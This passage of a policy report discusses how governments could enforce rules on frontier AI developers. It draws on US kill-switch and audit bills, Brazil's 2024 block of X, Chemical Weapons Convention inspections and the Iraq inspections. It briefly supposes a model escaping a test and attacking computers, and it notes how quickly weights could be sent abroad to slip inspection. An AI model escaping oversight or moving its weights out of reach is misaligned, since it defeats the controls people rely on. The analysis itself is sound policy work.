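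Anthropic wants the government to go to court before blocking a model. In a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, on 15 October, it argued that officials should be able to ask a judge to block a model when a review finds that it poses a serious risk. The Senate proposal would presumably keep the model off the market while the company sued, whereas Anthropic's would let the company release it unless officials persuaded a judge to stop it.

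Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial interest in making its products harder to ban. Its proposal is still reasonable if judges can act quickly. American courts can issue temporary orders within hours, and a judge could hear secret evidence in private. A rule that made officials wait months for a full trial would be useless against a model about to be released. If a model were already attacking other systems, even a few hours might be too long, and the government would need to act before asking a judge.

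In its letter, Anthropic also opposed requiring developers to build switches that shut down whole models. It preferred to disable the AI agent causing trouble or cut off a particular customer. That would spare millions of users who had done nothing wrong, and the AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary order such limited steps. But targeted measures work only if the company knows which agents or customers are responsible. Anthropic's objection is also hard to reconcile with its actions in June, when it switched off two models for everyone within five hours. If it can already do that, a duty to remain able to do it should add little burden. A stronger objection is that a company's switch cannot stop a copy of the weights on someone else's computers.

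### Prospects in Congress

The House bills had made little progress by the end of November. Lieu's bill was with the Homeland Security Committee, and he wanted a vote before the current Congress ended on 3 January 2027. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. Any bill not passed by January will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

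*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes three other proposals from September. Senator John Kennedy planned his own kill switch bill, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. None had a date for a vote.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors must also decide what happens to state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers over transparency, outside audits and incident reports, which could have ended the Illinois audit before it began. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. The full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Illinois audit might then matter mainly for companies that the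 federal audit would not cover, such as a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had spent less than $1 billion on AI over three years.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and at least 56 to 44 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto without Republican votes. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump in September as opposed to regulation, though he has since signed an accord that leaves room for later laws. Unless he accepts a federal law, the first compulsory outside audit of an American frontier developer will probably be the one that Illinois requires in 2028.

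## A court against a foreign platform: Brazil and X, 2024

American courts can reach most leading AI developers' executives, offices and bank accounts, which few other governments can do. In August 2024, Elon Musk's social network X, formerly Twitter, was openly refusing orders from Brazil's highest court and had closed its Brazilian office. The court ordered a nationwide block, and within six weeks X had done everything the court asked.

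### From the first orders to the block

The dispute grew out of a police inquiry into obstruction of justice and incitement to crime. According to a decision of the court, the Supremo Tribunal Federal, online profiles announced a campaign in March 2024 to expose federal police officers working on its cases. Users then published photographs of one officer and his family, including a child. One account posted his picture under the word "Wanted", and another user replied "dead or alive?", according to Human Rights Watch (2024).

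On 7 August, Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who oversaw the case, ordered X to suspend the accounts. X neither obeyed nor appealed, and Moraes fined it. On 17 August, X said that he had threatened to arrest its legal representative in Brazil. It dismissed its Brazilian staff and closed the office, but Brazilians could still use the site. Moraes then gave Musk 24 hours to name a new representative, according to Brasil de Fato's *Is it the end?* (2024). The court published this summons on X.

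Musk let the deadline pass. On 30 August, Moraes suspended X throughout Brazil until it obeyed his orders, paid its fines and named a representative. Justice Cristiano Zanin (2024) restated these terms in his opinion, along with a daily fine of R$50,000 (about $9,000) for people who got round the block, for example with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. O Jacaré (2024) reported that Anatel, the telecoms regulator, had 24 hours to carry out the suspension and notify network operators. Moraes had also ordered Apple and Google to remove VPN apps from their stores, but he withdrew that order the same day.

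Around the same time, Moraes froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet provider owned by SpaceX, which Musk also controls, to cover X's fines. As an internet provider, Starlink also had to block X for its customers, and it told Anatel informally that it would not do so until Moraes released its accounts. On 3 September it agreed to block X but still called the freeze illegal, according to ABC News' *Musk's Starlink backtracks and will comply with judge's order to block X*. By then it had missed a deadline for a new appeal, according to Interaksyon's *Starlink backtracks, complies with order blocking X in Brazil, says regulator* (2024).

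On 11 September, Moraes ordered the transfer of R$18.35 million (about $3.3 million) from X's and Starlink's frozen accounts to the treasury. He then released the accounts, according to JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024), but kept X offline.

By the end of the month X had suspended the accounts and named a representative, but it had not shown that it had paid all its fines. It then sent the money to the wrong bank account (Global Voices, *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down*, 2024). Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October, after X had paid about R$28.6 million (roughly $5.2 million) in fines, according to A Gazeta do Acre (2024).

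### What Brazil could reach

International lawyers distinguish between a state's power to make rules, its courts' power to judge, and its power to enforce the result. Brazil could make rules about what a foreign company showed Brazilians, and Moraes could rule against that company while its managers stayed in the United States. But a state can generally enforce its laws and rulings only within its own territory, as an international court held in the *Lotus* case of 1927.

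Moraes could therefore give orders to banks and network operators in Brazil, but he could not send police to X's American headquarters or have them disable an account on a server there. He could ask the United States for help, though an American court would probably not enforce an order against political speech that the First Amendment protects.

A later case shows that such an order has little force abroad by itself. In February 2025, the video platform Rumble and Trump Media, Donald Trump's media company, sued Moraes in a Florida federal court over his orders to remove accounts. The judge declined to issue an emergency order against him because she saw no need for one. Nobody had delivered his demands through the channels that treaties require, so the companies did not have to obey them in the United States, and nobody had tried to enforce them there. The lawsuit was still pending in July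 2026, when the companies opposed Brazil's attempt to have it dismissed (Lopez (2026), in *Trump Media and Rumble Refuse to Drop Their US Lawsuit*).

A state can still use penalties at home to change what a company does elsewhere. The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee complained that Brazilian officials regularly ordered platforms to remove content worldwide or pay daily fines. A company with valuable business in Brazil might obey such an order even though Brazil could not enforce it in California.

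### Why X gave in

Moraes's threat against X's representative backfired at first. A local employee can receive court orders and be punished if the company ignores them, so X removed her and closed the office, which left Moraes with no staff to threaten. X reappointed her only after he made having a representative a condition of lifting the block.

In 2024 it was arguable whether X had to have a representative in Brazil. Two Brazilian law professors, Meyer and Bustamante (2024), wrote in *Musk's X Banned in Brazil* that the civil code "supposedly" required one. The court removed most of the doubt in June 2025, when it ruled that internet companies active in Brazil must keep a representative there with the power to carry out judgments and pay fines. The same ruling made platforms liable for some illegal posts without a prior court order. A year later the court gave platforms 60 days to adapt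 to the ruling, according to RTP's *Redes sociais têm 60 dias para adotarem normas sobre conteúdo ilegal*.

The fines were small for a company of this size, totalling about 0.01% of what Musk had paid for X. But X did not keep enough money in Brazil to cover even the first R$18.35 million, and about R$11 million of that came from Starlink. Starlink was much more exposed than X because it had paying customers and ground stations in Brazil, and an operating licence that Anatel could have revoked.

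Human Rights Watch cites Brazilian media reports that pressure on Starlink made Musk back down. That pressure clearly explains why Starlink agreed to block X, but it explains X's compliance less well, because X met the court's demands only after Moraes had released Starlink's accounts. Musk may have feared another freeze or the loss of Starlink's licence, but by then X was also losing its Brazilian audience every day because of the block.

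The block depended on network operators, which need Anatel's permission to do business and so had good reason to obey. On 18 September the block briefly failed. X had begun routing its traffic through Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, and operators could not easily block X without cutting off some of the others. X called the change inadvertent, and Cloudflare's chief executive denied helping either side. X's traffic was reportedly separate again within about a day, and the operators resumed blocking. Moraes responded to the lapse with a further fine.

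Estimates of X's Brazilian users ranged from 20 million to 40 million, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk's X is back in Brazil after its suspension*. Bluesky, a rival network, gained more than a million Brazilian users within days of the order. But Fortune (2024) reported that neither Bluesky nor Meta's Threads attracted an audience close to X's. People use a social network because other people are on it, so many of those who left had a reason to come back. X probably lost more from going weeks without Brazilian readers and advertisers than from users leaving permanently.

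A block works when the company wants to keep its users in the country more than it wants to resist. Rumble, unlike X, did not give in when Moraes blocked it in February 2025, two days after it sued him. It had already withdrawn from Brazil in December 2023 rather than remove accounts. The messaging service Telegram obeyed Moraes within hours of a suspension order, according to Meyer and Bustamante.

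### Was it lawful and fair?

Many of the objections concern Moraes. In 2019 the court opened an inquiry into false news and threats against its own justices, which made it both investigator and trial court. Moraes took charge of that inquiry and, by one newspaper's count, about 20 others. Meyer and Bustamante accept that Brazilian law lets a justice oversee criminal investigations, but they argue that giving one justice so much power, with little disclosure, endangers due process.

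Defenders of Justice Alexandre de Moraes can point out that a panel of five justices reviewed his suspension of X on the next working day and upheld it unanimously. Agência Brasil's *Supreme Court upholds suspension of X in Brazil* (2024) reports Justice Cármen Lúcia's view that X's repeated and unjustified disregard for Brazilian law called for a firm judicial response. The panel's review was a real check, but it was quick. The justices voted online, and the full court of 11 did not decide the case. X also weakened its complaint about due process by not appealing the August orders.

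In March 2026, Moraes closed a separate inquiry into whether Musk and X had obstructed justice. The prosecutor general had found no evidence that they had done so deliberately, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Brazil closes probe into X over blocked accounts*. This undercuts the accusation of a criminal scheme, but X still disobeyed the court, which was the basis for the block.

The block silenced millions of people who had done nothing wrong. Human Rights Watch found no sign in Moraes's leaked decisions that he had weighed their rights. He also tended to suspend whole accounts indefinitely, in secret orders, without telling their owners how to get them back. The Inter-American Law Review cites a declaration by the region's human rights commission that blocking an entire platform is an extreme measure. The court replies that threats against a police officer's family are not protected speech,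 and that it tried orders and fines first. Musk's refusal was also selective, because X had agreed in May 2024 to suspend accounts linked to opponents of Turkey's president. Moraes had a strong case for removing the threats, but a weaker one for suspending whole accounts, which also blocked anything else their owners might post.

When Moraes froze Starlink's money, he treated SpaceX, which owns Starlink, and X as a single group because Musk controlled both. Companies are normally liable only for their own debts, and SpaceX had outside investors who may have owned no part of X. Treating the companies as a group prevents an owner from keeping all his money in one company while another ignores the courts, but it also makes investors pay for decisions they did not make. Some of Moraes's colleagues privately thought the freeze excessive, according to the Brazilian journalist Andréia Sadi. The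 objection that SpaceX's investors had no stake in X would carry less weight today, because SpaceX has since acquired xAI, the owner of X.

**Fines on users.** The daily R$50,000 fine for using a VPN was the least defensible part of the order. It was about 35 times the monthly minimum wage, and it threatened people who had not taken part in the case. The Brazilian bar association objected that it denied them due process. *Turma do Supremo endossa medidas contra Musk* (Azedo, 2024) reports that Moraes told the panel he meant only people who used subterfuge to defeat the court's decision, but reaching a blocked site through a VPN could easily count as subterfuge. Justice Luiz Fux supported the block but did not want the decision to apply indiscriminately to people who were not parties, according to Brasil de Fato. The fine was also hard to enforce, and one Brazilian congressman openly posted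 that he was using a VPN.

### The same levers against an AI developer

Suppose Brazil ordered an American AI developer to let government experts test its newest model, and the developer refused. Network operators could block the developer's chatbot much as they blocked X. But many businesses use AI models through large cloud companies, and blocking those companies would cut off many unrelated services, so the court would have to order them to stop offering the model in Brazil. They would probably obey, because several have data centres near São Paulo that they would not want to put at risk.

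Competition might hurt a blocked AI developer more than it hurt X. People can change chatbots without leaving friends and followers behind, so the developer could permanently lose customers after a month's block. Brazilians would lose little if several models were about equally capable, but if the blocked model were much better than the rest, Brazilian companies might press their government to restore access.

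How much a court could freeze would depend on what the developer and its corporate group had in the country. Even if the developer kept no money in Brazil, a court could stop Brazilian banks and card companies from passing on subscription payments. A court would have more leverage over xAI, which now shares a parent with Starlink. It would find it much harder to justify seizing the property of a cloud company with a minority stake in a developer, because such an investor does not control the developer's decisions.

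Even if a developer gave in to a block, Brazil might not get what it wanted. Moraes could easily check whether X had obeyed, because anyone in Brazil could see whether the accounts were still visible. A government cannot so easily check whether a developer has cooperated fully with a test. A block only gives the developer a reason to offer access to its model for inspection. The EU's power to restrict a model works the same way, with a much larger market at stake.

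A block would not stop training either. The developer could continue in an American data centre, and would have slightly more computing power for it if it no longer served Brazilian customers. It would lose revenue, but Brazil provides too small a share of a large developer's sales to make it abandon a model. If a model then escaped a test and attacked computers in Brazil, a block on the chatbot would not protect them.

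The developer's own government might also retaliate. In July 2025, Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, citing the prosecution of his ally, former president Jair Bolsonaro, and Brazilian court orders to American social media companies. The US Treasury sanctioned Moraes the same month and lifted the sanctions in December. A government that blocked an American AI developer would have to consider that the US might respond with tariffs on its exports or sanctions on its judges.

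## Treaty inspections of private plants: the Chemical Weapons Convention

Brazil could act against X only on its own territory, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets international inspectors enter companies' premises in its member countries. The convention bans chemical weapons, and 193 states have joined it. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague and visit ordinary chemical plants as well as military sites.

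Inspectors need to see ordinary plants because many ingredients of chemical weapons have peaceful uses. Ink makers, for example, use thiodiglycol, a solvent that is also an ingredient of mustard gas. The treaty text, published by the OPCW, therefore defines a chemical weapon partly by its purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Inspectors can check the quantities against a plant's records.

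### From the treaty to the factory gate

The Convention binds governments. Article VII requires each government to forbid people and companies on its territory to do what the Convention bans, and to set up a National Authority that deals with the OPCW. Article VI requires it to declare plants that handle certain chemicals and to open them to inspection. Governments pass these duties on to companies through domestic law, which an owner can lobby against or challenge in the national courts.

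If a government has not passed a law to implement the convention, an unwilling plant owner may have no duty to admit inspectors. According to the OPCW (2026), 131 of the 193 members had reported laws covering all the basic measures by March, 36 had laws covering only some, and 26 had passed none or had not reported. Nearly a third of members may have gaps in their laws. These figures are only a rough guide to inspections, because the OPCW reports them in connection with criminal bans on chemical weapons, not access to plants.

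The United States was also slow to implement the treaty. The Senate approved it in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998, and inspections of private American plants began only in 2000.

American chemical companies had supported joining the convention, partly because they would have lost customers if the United States had stayed out. From April 2000, members could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals, which include thiodiglycol, with countries outside the treaty.

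### Routine inspections

The Convention lists the chemicals of greatest concern in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other substances with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses. Industry makes large amounts of Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

A plant that handles more than 10 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year is open to routine inspection. The OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice, and its inspectors may stay for up to 96 hours. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the threshold is 200 tonnes, the notice is five days, and the visit lasts at most 24 hours. The inspectors compare the plant's equipment and records with the government's declarations, and look for signs that anyone has made a Schedule 1 chemical there.

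Officials from the host government escort the inspectors. Guidance from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention makes these escorts responsible for protecting the plant's confidential information.

According to Diplomat Magazine, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year when the treaty had 191 members (it now has 193). More than 80 countries had plants open to inspection, so each averaged about three inspections a year. A company could expect an occasional inspection as part of doing business, and being inspected did not imply that it was under suspicion.

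The OPCW can send inspectors only if its members pay for them. On 23 November 2026 its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the organisation was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million. She had already told staff that operational activities would pause in December. The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reports an expert's estimate that the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution by October. If so, the unpaid American share was nearly €14 million, about two-thirds of the gap. A large member can therefore weaken inspections around the world by not paying its contribution, even if it never refuses an inspection.

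### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Routine inspections cover declared plants, but a government making nerve gas would be very unlikely to declare the plant. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*) therefore lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, declared or not.

The accusing state sends its request to the OPCW's director-general and its 41-member Executive Council. The request must identify the site and include the information behind the suspicion. The inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes within 12 hours to stop it because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The inspection therefore proceeds if at least 11 members do not vote against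 it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the timetable. In the table, hour 0 is when the inspection team arrives at the point of entry, normally an airport, and the other times are the latest the rules allow for an undeclared site.

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| −12 | The director-general sends the accused state the request, including the site's location. |
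| 0 | The inspectors arrive and present their mandate. |
| 12 | The state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site. |
| 24 | The state accepts the boundary in the request or proposes a wider one. |
| 36 | The state has brought the inspectors to the boundary, where they begin watching the exits. |
| 108 | The state lets them inside. If the two sides still disagree about the boundary, the state's version stands. |
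| 192 | The inspection ends, 84 hours after the inspectors got in, unless the state agrees to extend it. |

While they wait outside, the inspectors may photograph traffic, take air and soil samples, and search departing vehicles, but not people or their private cars. Citizens of the accusing and accused states may not serve on the team.

Inside the site, inspectors have managed access, which lets the company protect secrets unrelated to weapons. Suppose they want to enter a paint factory's laboratory, where the company is developing a secret coating. Staff may put papers away, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present. The inspectors then learn that the sample contains no nerve agent, but not what the coating is made of. If the state keeps them out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way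 that the room isn't being used for weapons work, perhaps by letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

The state may also ask the inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random. If two of a site's 20 buildings contain evidence and the inspectors choose five, they have about a 45% chance of entering at least one of the two. That is a serious risk for a violator, but finding nothing would be only weak evidence of compliance.

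The team's final report covers its findings and how far the state cooperated. The Council then considers whether the state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. Members can suspend some of the rights of a state that broke the treaty or, in grave cases, take the matter to the UN Security Council, but the OPCW cannot fine the factory's owner.

### Why nobody has used it

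No government is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since 1997, although several have accused others of cheating. This pattern continued in 2026. In November the British government accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Russia had already used a milder procedure under Article IX, which lets a member ask another for clarification. In July its envoy complained that Germany and other Western states had not answered, according to Mail.ru's *Запад не хочет реагировать на запрос РФ о химических инцидентах на Украине*.

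The threat of a challenge inspection may deter some countries from cheating, and optimists say this is why none has been needed. But it did not deter Syria. The OPCW reported for years that Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was neither accurate nor complete, and still no member requested one. Members had other options, since the OPCW already had teams examining the declaration and investigating chemical attacks.

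A more convincing explanation is that accusing another state is risky. The accuser must hand over information that may expose its spies, and the accused may retaliate by requesting an inspection in return. The inspectors may also find nothing, which the accused would present as proof of innocence. Even a guilty state could hide the evidence in time, because it gets 12 hours' notice and then up to four and a half days before it must let the inspectors in.

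Evidence can disappear even when the government is cooperating. In January 2026 an OPCW team went to a site near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons. Syria's new authorities, who had promised to help, told the team the cylinders were gone. Someone had removed them on 24 December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. The team also found that more than a dozen large storage containers had been emptied, but it could still take samples from them.

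An AI treaty that depended on accusations would probably have the same trouble, because governments find it much easier to accept a visit that every comparable site receives.

### The American implementing act

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, codified in the US Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, shows how much a national law can change what inspectors may do. OPCW inspectors need permission from the US National Authority to enter any American site, and an FBI agent must generally accompany them. Officials from the Environmental Protection Agency and OSHA, the workplace-safety agency that Barlow turned away, may not accompany them, so a company can admit the inspectors without worrying that pollution or safety officials will join them.

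The owner may still withhold consent "for any reason or no reason". The government must then get a warrant, and the kind of warrant depends on the inspection.

For a routine inspection, the US government needs an administrative warrant. A judge must issue one promptly if an official swears, among other things, that the plant has to report its chemicals, that the OPCW chose it by the treaty's procedures, and that the visit would not exceed the yearly limits. These requirements follow the rule from *Barlow's* that inspectors must choose businesses under a neutral plan.

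The government needs a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, for a challenge inspection. Congress probably asked for more than the Constitution requires, because under *Barlow's* an agency can get an administrative warrant by pointing to evidence of a violation. The stricter rule is understandable, since a challenge inspection begins with an accusation and an FBI agent who sees evidence of a crime can use it. But the rule could put the United States in breach of the treaty, because the Convention lets a state take account of its constitutional limits on searches but not of extra limits added by its legislature. If a judge found another country's evidence too weak, American officials would have to offer some other way to answer the accusation.

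Once inspectors have a warrant, an owner who wilfully refuses entry breaks the law. The Act sets a maximum civil penalty of $25,000, and each day of refusal counts as a separate violation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Civil Monetary Penalty Adjustments for Inflation* (2024) raises the maximum to $48,119. A company that refused for a whole year would owe at most about $17.6 million, less than the AI Kill Switch Act would charge for one day. Executives would worry more about the other consequences, because a knowing refusal can also bring up to a year in prison, and the US Code lets federal judges order a company to comply.

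### The President's power to refuse

Section 6727 lets the President deny a request to inspect any American facility if the inspection may threaten national security. The treaty gives states no such power. A state may protect military secrets through managed access, by covering equipment or closing off a room, but it must still let the inspectors onto the site and try to answer the accusation.

A president who used section 6727 would act lawfully under American law but would probably break the treaty, because a state generally cannot cite its own laws to excuse a breach. Other members could complain or take the matter to the Security Council, where the United States could veto any action.

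The exception also weakens American demands on other members. Suppose Washington requested a challenge inspection of a suspect factory abroad, and that country's president refused on national security grounds. American diplomats could call the refusal a breach of the treaty, but they would have to explain why their own president has the same power. Another provision forbids inspectors to send samples from American sites to laboratories abroad. If every member imposed the same rule, the OPCW would have to rely on portable equipment or on laboratories in the country it was inspecting.

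The United States has many secret sites unconnected with chemical weapons, and an enemy might use an inspection to look inside one. Defenders of the exception can fairly cite this danger, but managed access exists to deal with it, and the President can also object to individual inspectors. A power to refuse inspections altogether is most useful when those protections would not be enough, which is also when other countries have most reason to be suspicious.

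### The biological weapons protocol

A treaty has banned biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. From 1995, diplomats in Geneva negotiated a protocol that would have added them. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare certain laboratories and vaccine plants, opened these to occasional visits, and allowed investigations of suspected breaches. The negotiations collapsed after the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced in July 2001 that his government could not support the draft and did not think further changes would make it acceptable.

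Mahley argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would put defence and business secrets at risk. American drug companies had lobbied hard against routine visits because their most valuable secrets were the microbes and processes that an inspector would want to examine. A chemical inspector can test a sample for sarin and ignore everything else, but a rival with a stolen sample of a drug company's microbe can grow as much of it as it likes.

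Mahley also had a fair point that violations would be hard to detect. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy a culture within hours. Supporters answered that visits would still make cheating riskier, and that the chemical industry had adapted to inspections.

Industry's objections probably did not decide the matter alone. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American research on defences against germ weapons, some of it close to what the treaty forbids. The government therefore had its own reasons to keep inspectors away. With AI, a developer and its government could likewise both have reasons to resist inspection, because the developer's trade secrets may also be useful to the country's intelligence services.

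### Plans for an AI inspectorate

OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that the most powerful AI projects might eventually need an international authority, one that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict their use. They compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants. A more detailed plan comes from Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. National regulators would do much of the work, and an international agency would set common standards, monitor whether members met them and eventually try out inspections of its own. The checks would cover:

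- **Chips.** Each advanced chip would have a number in a register, and auditors would check at random that its owner still had it and had not tampered with it.
- **Data centres.** Large ones would report how their chips were being used. An auditor could also send a mathematical puzzle to a random chip, since a late answer might mean that the chip was busy with a training run nobody had reported.
- **Training runs.** A developer would notify its government before a very large run and assess the risks. Later it might need approval.
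- **Models.** Outsiders would test them before release, perhaps with access to the weights.

Chips are the easiest of these to check. If 1% of a company's chips were missing, an auditor who looked for 300 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, however many the company owned. The top developers also depend on very few suppliers. Belfield notes that many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies, while each kind of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

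The plan needs governments' consent, and it gives them a reason to consent because a country without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips. Each government could also stop a company within its borders that refused oversight from building up a large stock of chips. The trade ban in the Chemical Weapons Convention works similarly, but a frontier developer needs chips far more than most countries need thiodiglycol, one of the chemicals the ban covers.

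This leverage is strong against a country that imports chips and wants more, but weak against the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced ones and already own huge numbers of them. Taiwan makes many of those chips using Dutch machines, so other governments could in theory cut off American supplies, but they would risk their relations with an ally they depend on for defence. China is developing its own chips. A cutoff would also take time to have an effect, because installed chips keep working for years.

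Belfield accepts that the plan depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous computing power in a few places. If developers learned to train them with far less, or to spread the work over many small sites, inspectors would learn much less from counting chips.

Another proposal, by Robert Trager and colleagues in 2023, would certify countries rather than companies. An international body would check whether each country's regulator enforced common standards, and members would refuse AI products from countries that failed. Foreign inspectors would then rarely need to enter a developer's office, which might make the treaty easier for the United States to accept. But other countries would have to trust the American regulator's account of American companies.

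Either plan would need a domestic law like the 1998 Act to bind a developer that objected. Congress would surely want a national security exception, which would matter much more for AI than it does for chemicals. Few paint factories have anything to do with national security, but the American government treats nearly every frontier model as a security matter, so a president could use the exception to refuse almost any worthwhile inspection.

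### Managed access to a file of weights

Some of the chemical inspection rules would make an AI inspection useless. They let a site cover its computers and log them off, which protects a paint maker's formulas but would hide everything an AI inspector had come to see. The 1998 Act also generally keeps inspectors away from research data. An AI treaty would have to give inspectors access to both the computers and the research data, and protect the model weights in some other way.

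The rule on samples is a better precedent for AI inspections. Under it, an inspector checking for nerve agent learns only whether it is present. An AI inspector could similarly bring a set of tests, run them on the developer's own machines under supervision, and leave with only the results, while the weights stayed in the building. The developer would have to accept that the inspectors learned what its model could do. Foreign governments might value that knowledge, but they could not use it to run the model.

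Inspectors would also need to know that they had tested the right model. The developer could give them a hash, a short code calculated from the whole weights file. If even one number in the file changes, so does the code, but nobody can work out the weights from it. The inspectors could return in a month and use the hash to check that the file was the same. But a hash cannot show that customers are using that file, or that the developer has no other, more dangerous model. To check those things, the inspectors would need to look at the systems that serve customers and at the records of past training runs.

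Monitoring what leaves an AI site would be much harder than at a factory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. A company could send a copy abroad in about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The chemical rules would give it 12 hours' notice and then up to 108 hours more. An AI inspectorate would have to arrive with almost no warning or monitor outgoing data all year round.

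A large training run is harder to hide than the model it produces, because it can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months and use as much electricity as a town. The power company's bills and the chip maker's sales records remain even if the developer deletes the weights. Managed access could therefore protect a developer's weights reasonably well while still giving inspectors some confidence that they knew about the largest training runs. Inspectors could be far less confident that they had seen every model, since a developer can make a dangerous new version of an existing one with a small fraction of the computing power.

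If an AI treaty copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on inspectors' nationality, a team sent on a challenge inspection of an American developer could include no Americans. Showing the model weights to a foreign team could break American export law, so Congress would have to exempt the inspectors in the implementing act. The rule would also exclude many of the people best qualified to inspect, because they are American.

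## Inspections imposed on a state: Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Iraq admitted weapons inspectors because it had lost a war, unlike the countries that agreed to inspections by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove its army out in February 1991. The UN Security Council then ordered Iraq to give up its most dangerous weapons and to let international inspectors check that it had.

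### The terms of the ceasefire

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991) required Iraq to "unconditionally accept" the destruction or removal of its chemical and biological weapons and of its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq also had to hand over any material it could use in a nuclear bomb. It had 15 days to declare what it held and where. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the declared sites and any others it chose, while the IAEA took charge of nuclear inspections.

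The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the order bound Iraq even without its consent. The Council also kept the trade embargo it had imposed after the invasion. Under paragraph 22, Iraq could freely sell its oil again only when the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. Each of the five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, China and the Soviet Union, whose seat Russia soon took) can veto such a decision, so any one of them could keep the embargo in place.

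Iraq also risked another war. The formal ceasefire began only when Iraq accepted the terms, and the United States and Britain later argued that a serious breach would revive the Council's 1990 permission to use force. Other Council members disputed this.

Iraq's foreign minister accepted the resolution on 6 April in a letter that called it unjust. The resolution bound Iraq anyway. A treaty is void if a state signs it because of an unlawful threat of force, but the Council had authorised the war, and its order did not need Iraq's signature. The inspectors still needed Iraq's cooperation, because they travelled on Iraqi roads with Iraqi escorts.

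Resolution 687 did not set out the inspectors' rights in detail, so UN officials drafted a list and sent it to Baghdad on 6 May. According to Tucker (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, Iraq rejected the list as an infringement of its sovereignty, then signed on 14 May under heavy pressure, including an implied threat of military action. Inspectors could visit any site without warning, and Iraq had no right to refuse. They could keep documents, interview staff, install cameras and take samples away for analysis. Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, calls this the most intrusive international inspection system ever put into practice.

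The UN's *Security Council resolution 707 (1991)*, adopted in August 1991 after Iraq had hidden equipment, demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to all areas, facilities, equipment and records. It also demanded that Iraq let inspectors fly their own planes and helicopters anywhere in the country. Iraq was not entitled to any notice, unlike a state facing a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

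UNSCOM had these powers before it had the means to use them. According to Gallucci and Sutterlin's *Robert Gallucci* (1998), it started with two diplomats, one other official and a secretary. When Gallucci, its American deputy head, asked his own government for bomb-disposal experts, officials told him they had already given enough, so he turned to private firms.

### The magnets

The IAEA had been inspecting Iraq by consent for years under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Its staff visited the main research centre, Tuwaitha, twice a year, but saw only the parts that Iraq had declared. Those parts covered little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992).

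The first inspection team to arrive under Resolution 687 found bombed buildings stripped of equipment. As the team left in May 1991, American satellites photographed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha and moving them.

A second team went looking for the discs in June. Following IAEA custom, it told the Iraqis in advance where it wanted to go, and they moved the discs or kept the team out. *Interview with David Kay* (Kay and Sutterlin, 2000) recounts how Kay, the American who took charge of the team, then told his escorts that he was going "toward" a base they already knew, but swerved across the highway to the gate of another one. The commander would not let him in but, apparently unaware of what was on his base, allowed inspectors to climb a water tower. From there they saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles carrying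 parts of calutrons, machines that use giant magnets to enrich uranium.

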